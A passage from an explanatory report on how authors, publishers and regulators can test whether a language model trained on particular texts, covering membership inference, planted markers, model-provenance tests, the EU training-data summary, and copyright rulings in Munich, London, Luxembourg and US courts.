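If a tester tries 1,000 prompts and each has a billion plausible continuations, a model that had not trained on the text would produce the right one about once in a million such tests. This formula explains why testers prefer long, distinctive passages and short prompts. But it assumes that all the continuations are about equally likely, which Zhang and colleagues admit is a simplification, and nobody can count the continuations. Matched controls are a way to measure how often a model produces the right text by chance, without these assumptions.

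### Dataset inference and unpublished drafts

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) proposed a different source of controls in *LLM Dataset Inference*, which compares an owner's published texts with similar texts that the owner never released. A newspaper, for example, might compare its articles with their earlier drafts, which cover the same events in the same style and which the developer could not have scraped. The method tests a whole collection of texts at once, so that many weak signals can add up to a strong one.

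The author must have such drafts, and they must be comparable to the published version. An editor has usually corrected and completed the published version, so a model might predict it better than the draft even if it trained on neither. The method requires the published version to be effectively a random choice from several equally good ones, which is not how newspapers choose what to print.

Zhang and colleagues think a more serious problem is that publishing a text changes what other people write. They ask the reader to suppose that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A copy of the novel with that name throughout would be an ideal unpublished version. If a developer removes every excerpt of the real novel from its training data, the data will still contain encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan discussions about Harry Potter,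 but nothing about Leo Osborne. The model will very likely give the real version a higher probability, and the test will then wrongly indicate that the developer used the book.

A model's ability to summarise a book is weak evidence that it trained on the book. Zhang and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's summaries of their work, but ChatGPT could have learned what it needed for those summaries from Wikipedia.

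This objection is strongest for famous books, which are also the ones a model is most likely to reproduce. If hardly anyone has written about a novel, its publication has had little effect on the rest of the web, and the author's unpublished chapters might be a fair comparison. Dataset inference could then be of some use to authors whose books the model does not reproduce. They would still have to persuade a court that the chapters they held back were no different in kind from the ones they published.

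*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that standard membership-inference tests cannot distinguish training on one exact record from training on other members of its "content family". It concludes that a positive score from the model alone is not valid proof of an individual copyright or licensing claim. This matters a great deal to somebody who owns or licensed one particular copy, but less if the question is only whether the text or a near-duplicate was in the training data.

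### Developers who rewrite the text or dispute the result

A developer that expects a lawsuit could paraphrase texts before training on them. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*. Their software has a language model write three new versions of each prose section, then keeps the one that best preserves the meaning while sharing the fewest words with the original. It leaves headings, citations and code unchanged. A more aggressive version also removes the document's structure and its names, numbers and dates.

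The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on documents from five collections, including Wikipedia and the medical database PubMed, and then applied membership tests using the original wording. The table gives results for a common kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. AUC is the chance that a test scores a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives results for the two-model comparison test, which did best on the original texts.

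| What the developer trained on | Average AUC, by collection | Training texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.66–0.69 | 12–20% |
| Paraphrases | 0.56–0.60 | 3–8% |
| Paraphrases without structure or facts | 0.52–0.55 | 1–6% |

Even when the developer did not try to evade detection, the best test missed at least four-fifths of the training texts. Paraphrasing the texts before training made it miss most of the rest, without making the model worse at answering questions about the documents. Other language models graded the answers, and the model trained on paraphrases averaged 52.8, compared with 49.5 for the model trained on the originals.

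Paraphrasing was a weaker defence when the researchers updated all of the model's weights, and membership tests still reached an AUC of 0.7–0.8 on models trained on paraphrases. Ertan and colleagues reply that a court needs a fixed threshold for deciding whether a text was used, and that paraphrasing moves the scores enough to make any threshold unreliable. That is a fair point about proof, but paraphrasing still hides the use of a text only partly. The experiments cover fine-tuning, in which the model saw each document three times. In initial training, a model typically sees a text once, and membership tests barely work even without paraphrasing.

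Ertan and colleagues did not test extraction, but paraphrasing the training text should also make extraction less effective. A model trained only on a rewritten novel is unlikely to produce the original sentences, but the developer would have to find and paraphrase every copy, including long quotations on other sites. Paraphrasing would also give the developer something new to disclose. Under the EU template, providers are asked which AI models generated their synthetic data, and a machine-written paraphrase would arguably count.

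A developer can also contest a result afterwards. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri showed how a model's owner could construct a "proof of repudiation". Each training step uses a batch of examples. For every step that used the disputed example, the owner looks for a batch without it that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and puts that batch in the training log instead. Anyone who replays the altered log gets nearly the same model, apparently trained without the disputed example.

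A model's owner who trained on an example can produce a misleading training log that omits it. The log gives the owner a plausible answer to a membership test, and the accuser has no easy way to show which log is real. Researchers demonstrated this on small image classifiers. It may not work for a large language model that can reproduce chapters of a novel, because it would be difficult to find other text that trained the model to produce the same long run of words. The owner would also have to hand over the log and the data behind it, which is more than most authors get to see.

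### Planted markers

All of these tests lack good controls. An author can solve that problem by creating the controls before publication. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing a string at random from a large set, planting it in the text, and keeping the unused strings for comparison.

Suppose a novelist generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, and hides it in the code of a web page that carries a sample chapter. When a new model comes out, the novelist computes the probability the model assigns to each string and ranks the strings from most to least probable. If the developer never used the page, the published string differs from the other 999 only in having been picked, which could not have affected the model, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. If it does come first, either the marked text was in the training data or a 1 in 1,000 coincidence has occurred.

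The novelist might decide in advance to accept any of the top k places. For a set of N strings, the bound is:

false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

Accepting a rank in the top ten of 1,000 gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. A news site that put a random nine-digit number in every article could estimate the real number's rank from a sample of the billion possible numbers.

This works where ordinary membership inference fails because the randomness comes from the author's draw. The author does not need to know the developer's data or methods, and the test still works if the model is unusual. The Harry Potter problem does not arise if the string is meaningless and hidden, because nobody will discuss it or write fan fiction about it. The author does need a record, made before the test, of which string was drawn. Otherwise a sceptic could say that the author looked at the ranking first and then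 claimed the winner. Testing 20 models also multiplies the risk of a false alarm by up to 20, which brings it to as much as 2% in the first example.

Most production models do not provide the probabilities needed to rank the strings. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) presents markers that work with text output alone. The markers are invisible Unicode characters scattered between the words. Each marker has a cue and a reply, which go into alternating sections of the document. To test a model, the owner prompts it with a section containing the cue and checks whether the output contains the reply. The owner then repeats the test with markers that were never published.

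The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on blogs, poems and news articles. In the main test, 40 or 60 of the 1,000 documents carried the marker. The models reproduced 29 of the 30 published markers at least once, and none of the 99 unused ones in more than 100,000 attempts.

Markers can still fail to detect that a model trained on a text, especially when few documents are marked. With only a few, the models almost never produced the reply. On the blogs, the rate rose sharply at about 40 marked documents for Llama and 60 for Mistral. A newspaper can easily mark that many articles, but a poet with a dozen poems online may not have enough.

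Li and colleagues also use the (1 − p)ⁿ formula for repeated attempts to estimate the chance of missing a marker. Their estimate for Mistral and 40 marked news articles is about 1 in 10²⁵, but one of the five markers in that setting failed completely. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, which they evidently are not, since a model may learn one marker well and another not at all. The bound on false accusations does not depend on this assumption, but failing to find a marker is no better evidence that a text was absent from the training data than failing to extract a novel.

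A marker also has to survive until training. These markers survived six standard pipelines for cleaning web text, including those behind C4 and FineWeb, two widely used training collections. But a developer looking for them could delete the invisible characters with a simple script. The test would then miss more often, but false accusations would not become more likely. Someone who knew the marker could also copy it into unrelated text, and Li and colleagues do not claim to protect against that.

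Their results are for fine-tuning on fewer than 20,000 documents. They do not claim that the method works for initial training, where a few dozen marked pages would be mixed with billions of others and the signal could be much weaker. Most disputes between authors and developers concern initial training.

Another approach marks a text through its choice of words. A language model rewrites the text to slightly favour words from a secret list, and the owner later checks whether the suspect model favours them too. Zhang and colleagues consider this method sound, and cite research in which the marker was detected when only 5% of the training text carried it. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, 5% would be about 370,000 novels, and few novelists would let software reword their prose.

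The hardest limit is that a marker must be in the text before the developer collects it. Authors can mark what they publish from now on, and may be able to tell copies apart by giving each a different marker. But the books in Books3 have been circulating for years without markers. If Finder put one in a new edition of *Killer Instinct*, the marker could show that a future model had trained on that edition, but not whether an existing model had trained on the old one.

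## What inclusion leaves unknown about source, date and permission

Suppose a newspaper publishes an investigation on its website in March 2023. A syndication site, which republishes stories from many papers, carries it the next day. A web archive saves the page, and a forum user pastes six paragraphs into a discussion. Two years later, a tester gets a language model to reproduce 200 words of those paragraphs. The tester has ruled out retrieval and run the same procedure on matched controls. The wording was almost certainly in the training data, but it could have come from any of the four copies.

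These copies could belong in different parts of the EU's training-data summary, and the 200 words do not show which copy the developer used or how it obtained that copy. If the developer's own crawler visited the newspaper's site, the article counts as scraped web content. If the developer downloaded the web archive as a public dataset, the article belongs under public datasets. If the syndication site sold the developer a licence to its stories, the article is licensed data. The forum's posts could have arrived in any of these ways, or through a data broker.

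The copies can also differ in permission. The newspaper may use its robots.txt file to tell AI crawlers to stay away, but that file covers only its own site, and the syndication site may have no such instructions. An opt-out that the newspaper added in 2024 also could not have stopped a crawler that came in 2023. The extracted words are the same whether the developer had a licence, ignored an opt-out or collected the article before there was one.

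### One text, many copies

Proof of inclusion does not show which copy of a passage was in the training data, because near-duplicates also count, as Cooper and colleagues recommend. The model may not even have learned the passage from a single document. In the deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues, the retrained models could still complete some passages that remained only as shorter fragments in other documents.

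Developers can fail to keep a source out even when they try. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found near-copies of Wikipedia articles from other sites in RefinedWeb, a web collection whose creators had excluded every page from wikipedia.org. A developer who trained on RefinedWeb could truthfully say that it took nothing from Wikipedia's own site, yet its model could still reproduce Wikipedia text. The open training collections in the study also contained no direct copy of the *New York Times* archive, and included the newspaper's articles only through Common Crawl.

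One collection can also contain copies of different ages. RedPajama, an open collection modelled on the training data of Meta's first Llama, includes a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023. But over 80% of the Wikipedia documents that Cheng and colleagues identified in RedPajama were versions from before 2023, and most of these came from web crawls.

Even an unremarkable sentence can appear many times in training data. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exact matches in two public training collections. One sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in the data for OLMo 2 and about ten times in the data for Pythia. These counts are minimums, since a copy with a different quotation mark would not match.

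Nik Khah also found that a simple loss-based membership test worked poorly on sentences with up to 1,000 copies. Its AUC was 0.60 for ordinary sentences and 0.83 for famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies (0.5 is guessing). The test therefore works best on widely copied texts, which are the hardest to trace to one source. The figure of 1,000 is rough because the famous group had only twelve lines. Extraction can succeed with far fewer copies. GPT-2, for example, reproduced some text from a single training document.

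Comparing developers' models does not solve the problem. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained models from three families on the same documents and found no overlap in the passages the models memorised. If one company's chatbot reproduces the investigation and another's does not, both companies may still have used the same copy.

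### Text learned from another model

The developer may never have collected any of the four copies. If it used distillation, the "teacher" model may have reproduced the article in the outputs on which the "student" trained. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a student is exposed to the teacher's training data in this way. The article's wording would still have been included in the student's training data, but its immediate source would have been the teacher model.

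Borkar and colleagues measured how much memorised text passes from a teacher model to a student model trained on its output. They fine-tuned a large Pythia model, the teacher, on a million web documents, had it continue the first 50 tokens of each, and trained a smaller student on the results. The student could complete about 0.07% of the original passages exactly, compared with 0.17% for a model of the same size trained on the original documents.

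Most of the passages the student memorised were easy, repetitive ones that the comparison model had memorised too. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the comparison model had not, and the student memorised 50 of them. In a second experiment, the student trained on the original documents but learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, and it memorised only 18. The first experiment is closer to the newspaper's case, though even there the student saw the real opening of every document.

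An earlier study of translation models, Dankers and Raunak's *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (2025), found more inheritance. It trained students on a teacher's translations instead of the human ones. The students reproduced 3.4% more of the human translations than models of the same size that had trained on them directly. That may partly reflect better translation, since a short sentence has only a few good translations. But translation skill does not easily explain a second result. Among the translations that each model reproduced, students produced the full translation after seeing at most three-quarters of the original sentence 57% more often than the directly trained models.

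Distillation is a less likely explanation for a long news passage, because the teacher model would have had to reproduce all 200 words while generating training data. Ordinary prompts seldom cause this. Barmina and colleagues found long matches in at most 0.03% of outputs. But at that rate, a developer who generated 100 million outputs could collect 30,000 such matches, though most might be licences and other boilerplate. A developer who blames distillation should be able to find the passage in the generated text it trained on.

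If the company trains on chatbot conversations, the article could also have entered the data when a user pasted it in to get a summary, without the company visiting any news site.

### Text fetched while answering

A model with retrieval can reproduce an article that was not in its training data. A tester can exclude retrieval completely by running an open-weight model on a computer with no internet connection or document store. For a production model, the best option is usually the company's developer interface, with search, file access and memory switched off. The tester should use a new account and record the settings so that others can repeat the test.

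Consumer chatbots are harder to test because the system may control when it searches. The newspaper could publish a new page containing a random string and ask the chatbot about the page. If the chatbot returns the string and its model predates the page, the system can retrieve outside text. If it does not return the string, the system may not have searched, or its index may not yet include the page. The newspaper can also check its server logs for a visit at the time of the test, but a system that reads a stored copy would not appear in them.

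If a company offers only a chatbot with hidden search, an outsider cannot rule out that a passage was retrieved rather than memorised. The company can check, because it has the full record of what the system added to the prompt. The European Commission's template does not require providers to describe retrieved text unless the model also learns from it, so a passage fetched from the newspaper's live page cannot contradict the provider's training-data summary. The difference between retrieval and training has also come up in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google at the EU's Court of Justice.

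### Clues to the source

Copies of the same article are rarely identical, and the differences can help identify which copy a model learned from. Suppose the investigation first gave the cost of a bridge as €14 million. The newspaper corrected this to €41 million two days later, but the syndication site never did. A tester with the model's weights can give it the preceding words and compare the probabilities of the two figures. If the wrong figure is much more probable, the model probably learned mainly from uncorrected copies. One such difference is weak evidence, since €14 million might be more probable for other reasons. Several differences that all favour the syndicated version would be much stronger evidence, but the source could still be an archive that saved the newspaper's page before the correction.

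A correction can also help date the collection. If the newspaper corrected a sentence in June 2024 and the model reproduces the corrected version, somebody collected at least one copy after the correction.

Cheng and colleagues used a similar idea to date whole collections. They took monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which month's versions each model predicted best. For three models trained on a collection called the Pile, that month was March 2020, the date of the collection's Wikipedia snapshot. For RedPajama's model it was around mid-2019, even though the training data included a 2023 snapshot, because older copies of the articles outnumbered those in the snapshot. The method therefore estimates when most copies date from, which may differ from when the data was last collected. It became less reliable with only 50 articles, so it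 would not date a single investigation.

Text around the article may identify a copy more directly. If a model finishes the investigation and continues with the syndication site's copyright notice, it probably learned from that site's page or an archived copy of it. Models can memorise a website's name along with the text beside it. When asked to translate "Electrical industry in Dominican", one of Dankers and Raunak's student models added "Republic" in German and then "AmarillasLatinas.net", as in the full training sentence.

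The newspaper could plan for this by putting a different hidden marker in each copy it controls. If the model reproduces the syndication site's marker, the text came through that site, but the developer may not have collected it there. A forum user who copied the marked page, or an archive that saved it, may have preserved the marker.

Public datasets can leave traces in the output of models trained on them. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, studied seven datasets, all filtered from Common Crawl. The datasets differ in formatting, vocabulary and subject matter. DCLM, for example, very often has blank lines between sentences because of the software that extracted its text. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to tell three of the datasets apart, then applied it to text generated by three models,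 each trained on a different one of them. It identified the right dataset for 89% of the texts, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

The method can also estimate the mix of sources in a model's training data. For a model trained on books, code, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, the classifier roughly recovered the proportions and attributed almost nothing to scientific papers from arXiv or to the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, neither of which was in the data. But it confused Common Crawl with C4, a dataset made from Common Crawl.

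The classifier could help to check whether a developer used a particular public dataset heavily, but it can't show where the developer got a specific article. Several datasets may contain the same article, and the classifier can choose only among those the tester already has. The models tested were also simple text predictors that would write freely from a single token, whereas a chatbot given one token tends to reply with an offer of help.

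### Tracing one model to another

If a developer built its model by modifying someone else's, an extracted passage may have come from the original model's training data. The EU template requires developers to name the original model, and several tests published in 2025 can show whether a model was built from another.

The most useful one for checking disclosures relies on the order of training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, start from the observation that models remember recent training text slightly better than earlier text. Developers normally shuffle their data before training. If a suspect model assigns higher probabilities to passages that came later in another developer's shuffled order, the most plausible explanation is that it descends from that developer's model. The test statistic is a rank correlation:

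ρ(log-probability of each passage under the suspect model, position of that passage in the original training order)

An unrelated model should show no correlation beyond chance, even if it trained on the same documents, because its developer shuffled them differently. The researchers can therefore calculate an exact p-value. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and got p-values of about 1 in 100 million or lower for all but six. The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 in tests on the original models, so the test needed a lot of text, from about 100,000 tokens for Pythia to 5 million for OLMo. The test also worked when the suspect model returned only text.

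The test also exposed a mistake in a model's documentation. According to its label, pythia-2.8b-deduped had trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but the correlation matched the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. This is close to what an authority checking a training-data summary would want, but the test was possible only because Pythia's training data and its order are public. For most commercial models, only the original developer could run it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that such a developer could reveal the training order of a harmless subset, such as Wikipedia articles, so that others could verify the result.

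A second test compares weights. A neural network has thousands of interchangeable internal units. Random numbers at the start of training determine their positions, and fine-tuning mostly leaves them there. If two models' units match position by position, the models almost certainly share an ancestor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs, even though one of the related models had trained on another 750 billion tokens after starting from its parent's weights.

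This test requires both models' weights, and somebody could defeat it by rearranging a model's units. The researchers developed a version that resists such manipulation but does not give exact p-values. A more serious limitation for disclosure is that they treat a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights, so a developer could train a model entirely on a rival's outputs and still pass the test.

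Outsiders who can only send prompts can check how often two models produce the same next word. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compared a suspect model's agreement with its supposed parent against its agreement with unrelated control models. On more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of the real ones. But heavy modification can hide a relationship, and Kuditipudi and colleagues found that unrelated models with similar training data can agree more than a parent and its descendant. False matches are a real risk because large developers all train on much of the same web. *Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test that needs only text from the suspect model but requires next-token scores from the source model. The test assumes that nobody has altered the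 suspect model to evade detection.

Distillation is harder to prove than modification. Mansour and Heckel found that a small classifier could not tell DeepSeek-V3's answers to one public set of prompts from GPT-4o's. A stronger classifier still made errors 30% of the time, and both classifiers did much better on other prompts. Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek may have trained on GPT-4o's answers to that set, but similar answers alone do not prove it. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to attribute individual sentences to a teacher by comparing the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student give them. The tester needs all three models and must already know or suspect which model was the teacher.

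### Checking the EU summary entry by entry

The table shows how much an extracted passage can help with each main entry in the EU template, assuming the tester has ruled out retrieval.

| Entry | Can extraction contradict it? | Can extraction confirm it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, if modified | Not alone | Not alone | Both models' weights, or the original's training order |
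| Amount of data | No | No | The developer's token counts |
| Latest collection date | Yes, with text first published later | No | Collection records |
| Types of content and languages | Yes, if the entry rules out a type that the model reproduces | Partly: it shows that some was present | Samples of the data |
| Large public datasets | Rarely | Weakly, with text found only in that dataset | Dataset versions and sizes |
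| Licensed data | No | No | Contracts and delivery records |
| Other private datasets | Rarely | Only with text that existed nowhere else | Suppliers' records |
| Crawler names and behaviour | No | No | Crawler and website logs |
| Scraped domains | Rarely | Weakly, with text found only on that site | Amount scraped from each domain |
| User data | Yes, if the provider denies using chats and the model reproduces a marker typed only into chats | Yes, with the same kind of marker | Account settings and data records |
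| Synthetic data | Rarely | Weakly | The generated text and the teacher's name |
| Respect for opt-outs | Only with text found solely on a site that had already opted out | No | Dated robots.txt files and crawler logs |

The collection date is the easiest entry to contradict, because a memorised article must have been collected after it was written. The tester has to show that the wording did not circulate earlier, for example in a press release. The developer's phrasing can also make the date harder to contradict. The AI Accountability Lab criticised Anthropic for writing that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, which leaves open whether other data was collected later.

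If the provider ticks "yes" for licensed text but the newspaper never signed a contract with it, the provider may still have obtained the investigation from the syndication site under a valid licence. The site's contract with the newspaper determines whether the site had the right to sell it.

When a model is trained on synthetic data, the newspaper may have to look for the source of its article in the summary for the teacher model that generated the data. The provider has to link to that summary if the teacher is on the market and has one. But an older teacher may not have a summary yet, and any summary that exists may be as vague as the provider's own.

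The domain list is among the hardest entries to test. If a large provider leaves the newspaper out, the omission is wrong only if the provider or its contractor scraped the newspaper's site directly (articles from a Common Crawl snapshot do not count), used the content for training, and took enough to put the site in the top 10%. Extraction helps show that the content was used for training, but it gives little evidence of how the provider obtained it or how much was scraped.

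The ranking depends on how much the provider scraped from a site, not on the site's size or importance. A national newspaper could lawfully rank below a hobby forum if its paywall let the crawler read only 40 articles. Extracting more of the newspaper's articles from the model would raise the minimum amount that the model must have learned from, but many of those articles could have come from copies elsewhere.

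The newspaper's server logs would help more. If they show that the provider's crawler downloaded 300,000 articles, and the model reproduces passages from many of them, the newspaper has good evidence of both scraping and training. If the provider has published a list of sites, the newspaper can also check it for much smaller sites, whose presence would suggest that its own site should have been listed. But the newspaper would still need the provider's figures for each domain to prove that omitting its site broke the rule.

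## How courts have treated extracted text

Courts dealt with extracted text before regulators did, but judges have seldom needed it to decide whether a work was in the training data. Lemley and Cooper count more than 100 pending lawsuits claiming that generative AI infringes copyright, most of them about training. They note that developers in the American training cases concede that their data contained the works and argue that using them was fair use. A newspaper suing a developer that denied using its articles would find few precedents.

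### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, Germany's music collecting society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the prompts were simple requests for the text or refrain of a named song, and ChatGPT answered with substantial parts of the lyrics, almost word for word. Some answers also contained invented text, mostly before and after the lyrics, but the court found the songs still recognisable.

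The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. Researchers use a 50-token minimum for much the same reason, but they also measure how often a model completes text it has never seen. Even without that measurement, the court's inference seems reliable when a model produces most of a song from its title alone, though it would be less reliable for a refrain that repeats one common phrase.

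In GEMA v OpenAI, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics but disagreed about whether the model contained copies of them. OpenAI argued that its models retain only statistical correlations learned from the dataset as a whole, and that users were responsible for the output their prompts produced. The court relied on research into memorisation and held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters. GEMA did not have to identify which parameters encoded them. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards some of the original recording but still lets a listener recognise the song.

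The ruling therefore supports using a model's output as evidence of what its weights encode. It gives much less guidance on how to prove that a text was in the training data, because no developer in the case argued that the lyrics were absent from it.

GEMA still needed the extracted text to win. The court accepted that training a language model generally falls within the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining, which covers automated analysis of works, but held that memorising whole lyrics goes beyond such analysis. On that reasoning, Joseph Finder could prove that *Killer Instinct* was in a model's training data and still lose, because the model reproduces almost none of it.

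The judgment is not final. Lemley and Cooper report that it is under appeal. Bird & Bird note that the Munich Higher Regional Court may review it and that the case could also go to the EU's Court of Justice.

### Photographs in London

A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court reached the opposite conclusion about Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. The picture agency Getty Images had originally complained about the training itself, but dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. A reproduced photograph could not have supplied that evidence, because an output does not show where the model was trained.

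On the remaining question, the court held that the finished model was not an infringing copy of Getty's images. In a passage that Lemley and Cooper quote, the court wrote that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images, and that any one image has only a limited effect on the weights.

This fairly describes what happens to a typical training image, but it doesn't settle what happens to a memorised one. Researchers had already extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion in 2023. Lemley and Cooper point out that the two courts considered different models, kinds of content and evidence, so the rulings conflict less than they appeared to in the headlines. A court that has seen a chatbot reproduce a song has a concrete reason to think the song is in the weights, which general testimony about how training works doesn't provide for any particular work.

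### The same result can prove inclusion but not a copy

American courts have not yet decided whether a model can itself be a copy of a work it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper predict that they will look at how easily somebody can get the work out. This would make the number of attempts legally important, although it matters much less for proving inclusion:

| What a tester gets from the model | Does it show inclusion? | Is the model a copy, on Lemley and Cooper's reading of US law? |
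|---|---|---|
| Nearly the whole book from a short prompt | Yes | Probably |
| Long passages, but only after hundreds or thousands of attempts | Yes, if matched controls do much worse | Probably not |
| Nothing, after thousands of attempts | No, but it does not rule inclusion out | No, as far as current methods can tell |

Lawyers are most likely to misunderstand each other over the second row. If a passage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, a judge may look at the 999 failures for each success and conclude that the model generates the passage on the fly and does not store it. But Lemley and Cooper give probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶ for closely matched books published after training. Compared with those, 1 in 1,000 is overwhelming evidence that the model was trained on the passage.

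Even the distinction between the first two rows depends partly on the tester's method. A passage with a probability of 0.1% may still be the most likely continuation of its prompt, and beam search will then often find it in a single run. An expert who used random sampling could truthfully testify that the passage takes about 1,000 attempts to extract, while an expert who used beam search could truthfully say it takes one.

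Some scholars object that extraction depends too heavily on prompts to show what is in the weights at all. They compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, which contains some information about the picture but needs further processing to produce a recognisable image. Lemley and Cooper reply that a separate system reconstructs the picture from the scan, whereas in extraction the model itself generates the words. Their reply holds as long as the prompt did not supply those words.

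### When the evidence of training was missing

Proof of inclusion became an issue in *Like Company v Google*, the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs news websites in Hungary, claims that Google trained Gemini models on its articles and that the chatbot reproduced them between June 2023 and May 2024. The Court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the chatbot's text as "partially identical" to the publisher's. Google maintains that any similarity is incidental, according to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*.

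Gemini can search the web while answering, so output partly identical to an article may not be evidence that the model was trained on it. The Wolters Kluwer blog post *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called the connection between the facts of the case and AI training "spurious at best".

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, reached a similar view on 3 November 2026. Two of the Hungarian court's four questions were about training, and Szpunar recommended that the Court refuse to answer them because they are hypothetical. One reason is that Like Company relies on a right that covers online uses of press articles, and Szpunar does not consider training an online use. The other is a lack of proof. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) states in a heading that "nothing supports the assumption" that Google trained Gemini on the articles.

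Szpunar was much more willing to accept that the chatbot had used the articles to answer questions, and presumed that it had. The difference makes sense because Gemini normally uses retrieval to answer questions about the news, and retrieval fully explains a partial match with a live web page. Some lawmakers want courts to presume use, but under the ordinary rules Like Company would have had to rule out retrieval to show training as well.

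A publisher would have to prove different things for the retrieval claim. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets out two factors that Advocate General Szpunar considers decisive for the reproduction right. The first is whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall. The second is whether the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Server logs could help establish the first, and a comparison of the two texts could help establish the second. An answer that only reports the same facts would not infringe.

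Szpunar also discussed training at length, including whether a trained model itself involves a reproduction, in case the judges want to rule on it. He called some of his views on these hypothetical matters provisional, so they are a weak basis for predicting how the Court would decide a case like GEMA's. His opinion does not bind the judges, who began deliberating in November and have not yet ruled.

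### What the American cases have used instead

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the results of extraction tests helped the developer. Meta conceded that the plaintiffs' books were in Llama's training data, so the tests bore on whether Llama could harm the market for those books. Meta's expert could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them, even with prompts designed to make it reproduce training text. The judge accepted that users could not meaningfully read the books through Llama.

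A run of 50 words and punctuation marks would roughly meet the minimum that researchers use for extraction. It could therefore have helped prove that a book was in the training data if Meta had denied it, but it could not substitute for a novel. The finding is limited to the books in the lawsuit. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book, so J. K. Rowling could bring a very different case about the same model.

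*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows that a developer's own records can establish facts that extracted text cannot, such as where its copies of books came from. The plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had reproduced their books. They relied on evidence obtained through the lawsuit, which showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. The judge held that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

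The lawsuit by the *New York Times* and other news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft may produce the most detailed American ruling on reproduced text. In 2025 the judge refused to dismiss claims that some outputs were substantially similar to the publishers' articles. The publishers have also been able to search OpenAI's training data under supervision. They assert rights in 10.8 million works, by Rijo's count in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). On 2 November, both sides were still waiting for a ruling on their requests for judgment without a full trial.

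The argument there is partly about how often ChatGPT reproduces articles for ordinary users. According to PayAuthors, a commercial site that tracks these cases, OpenAI told the court in October that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats (*OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The publishers filed their own opposition the same day, arguing that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them is fair use, according to PayAuthors' summary (*News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026).

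OpenAI's figure comes to about one chat in 830,000. If that rate is right, ordinary users rarely see copied articles, although a billion chats would contain about 1,200 such outputs. The figure's main limitation is that it depends on what people asked for, so it doesn't measure what the model has memorised. It also depends on how long a match had to be and which articles the expert searched for.

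Judges may struggle to establish which outputs a case is about. At an October 2026 hearing in the music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge complained of not getting clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The questions about proof and harm would differ depending on whether a user requested the lyrics by title, the lyrics appeared unprompted in a new song, or the publishers' own investigators extracted them.

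### What an expert witness should disclose

An American judge may soon decide what counts as expert evidence of memorisation. Authors are suing Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML over models whose developer has admitted downloading Books3. On 18 December 2026, the judge will hear requests to exclude two witnesses, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

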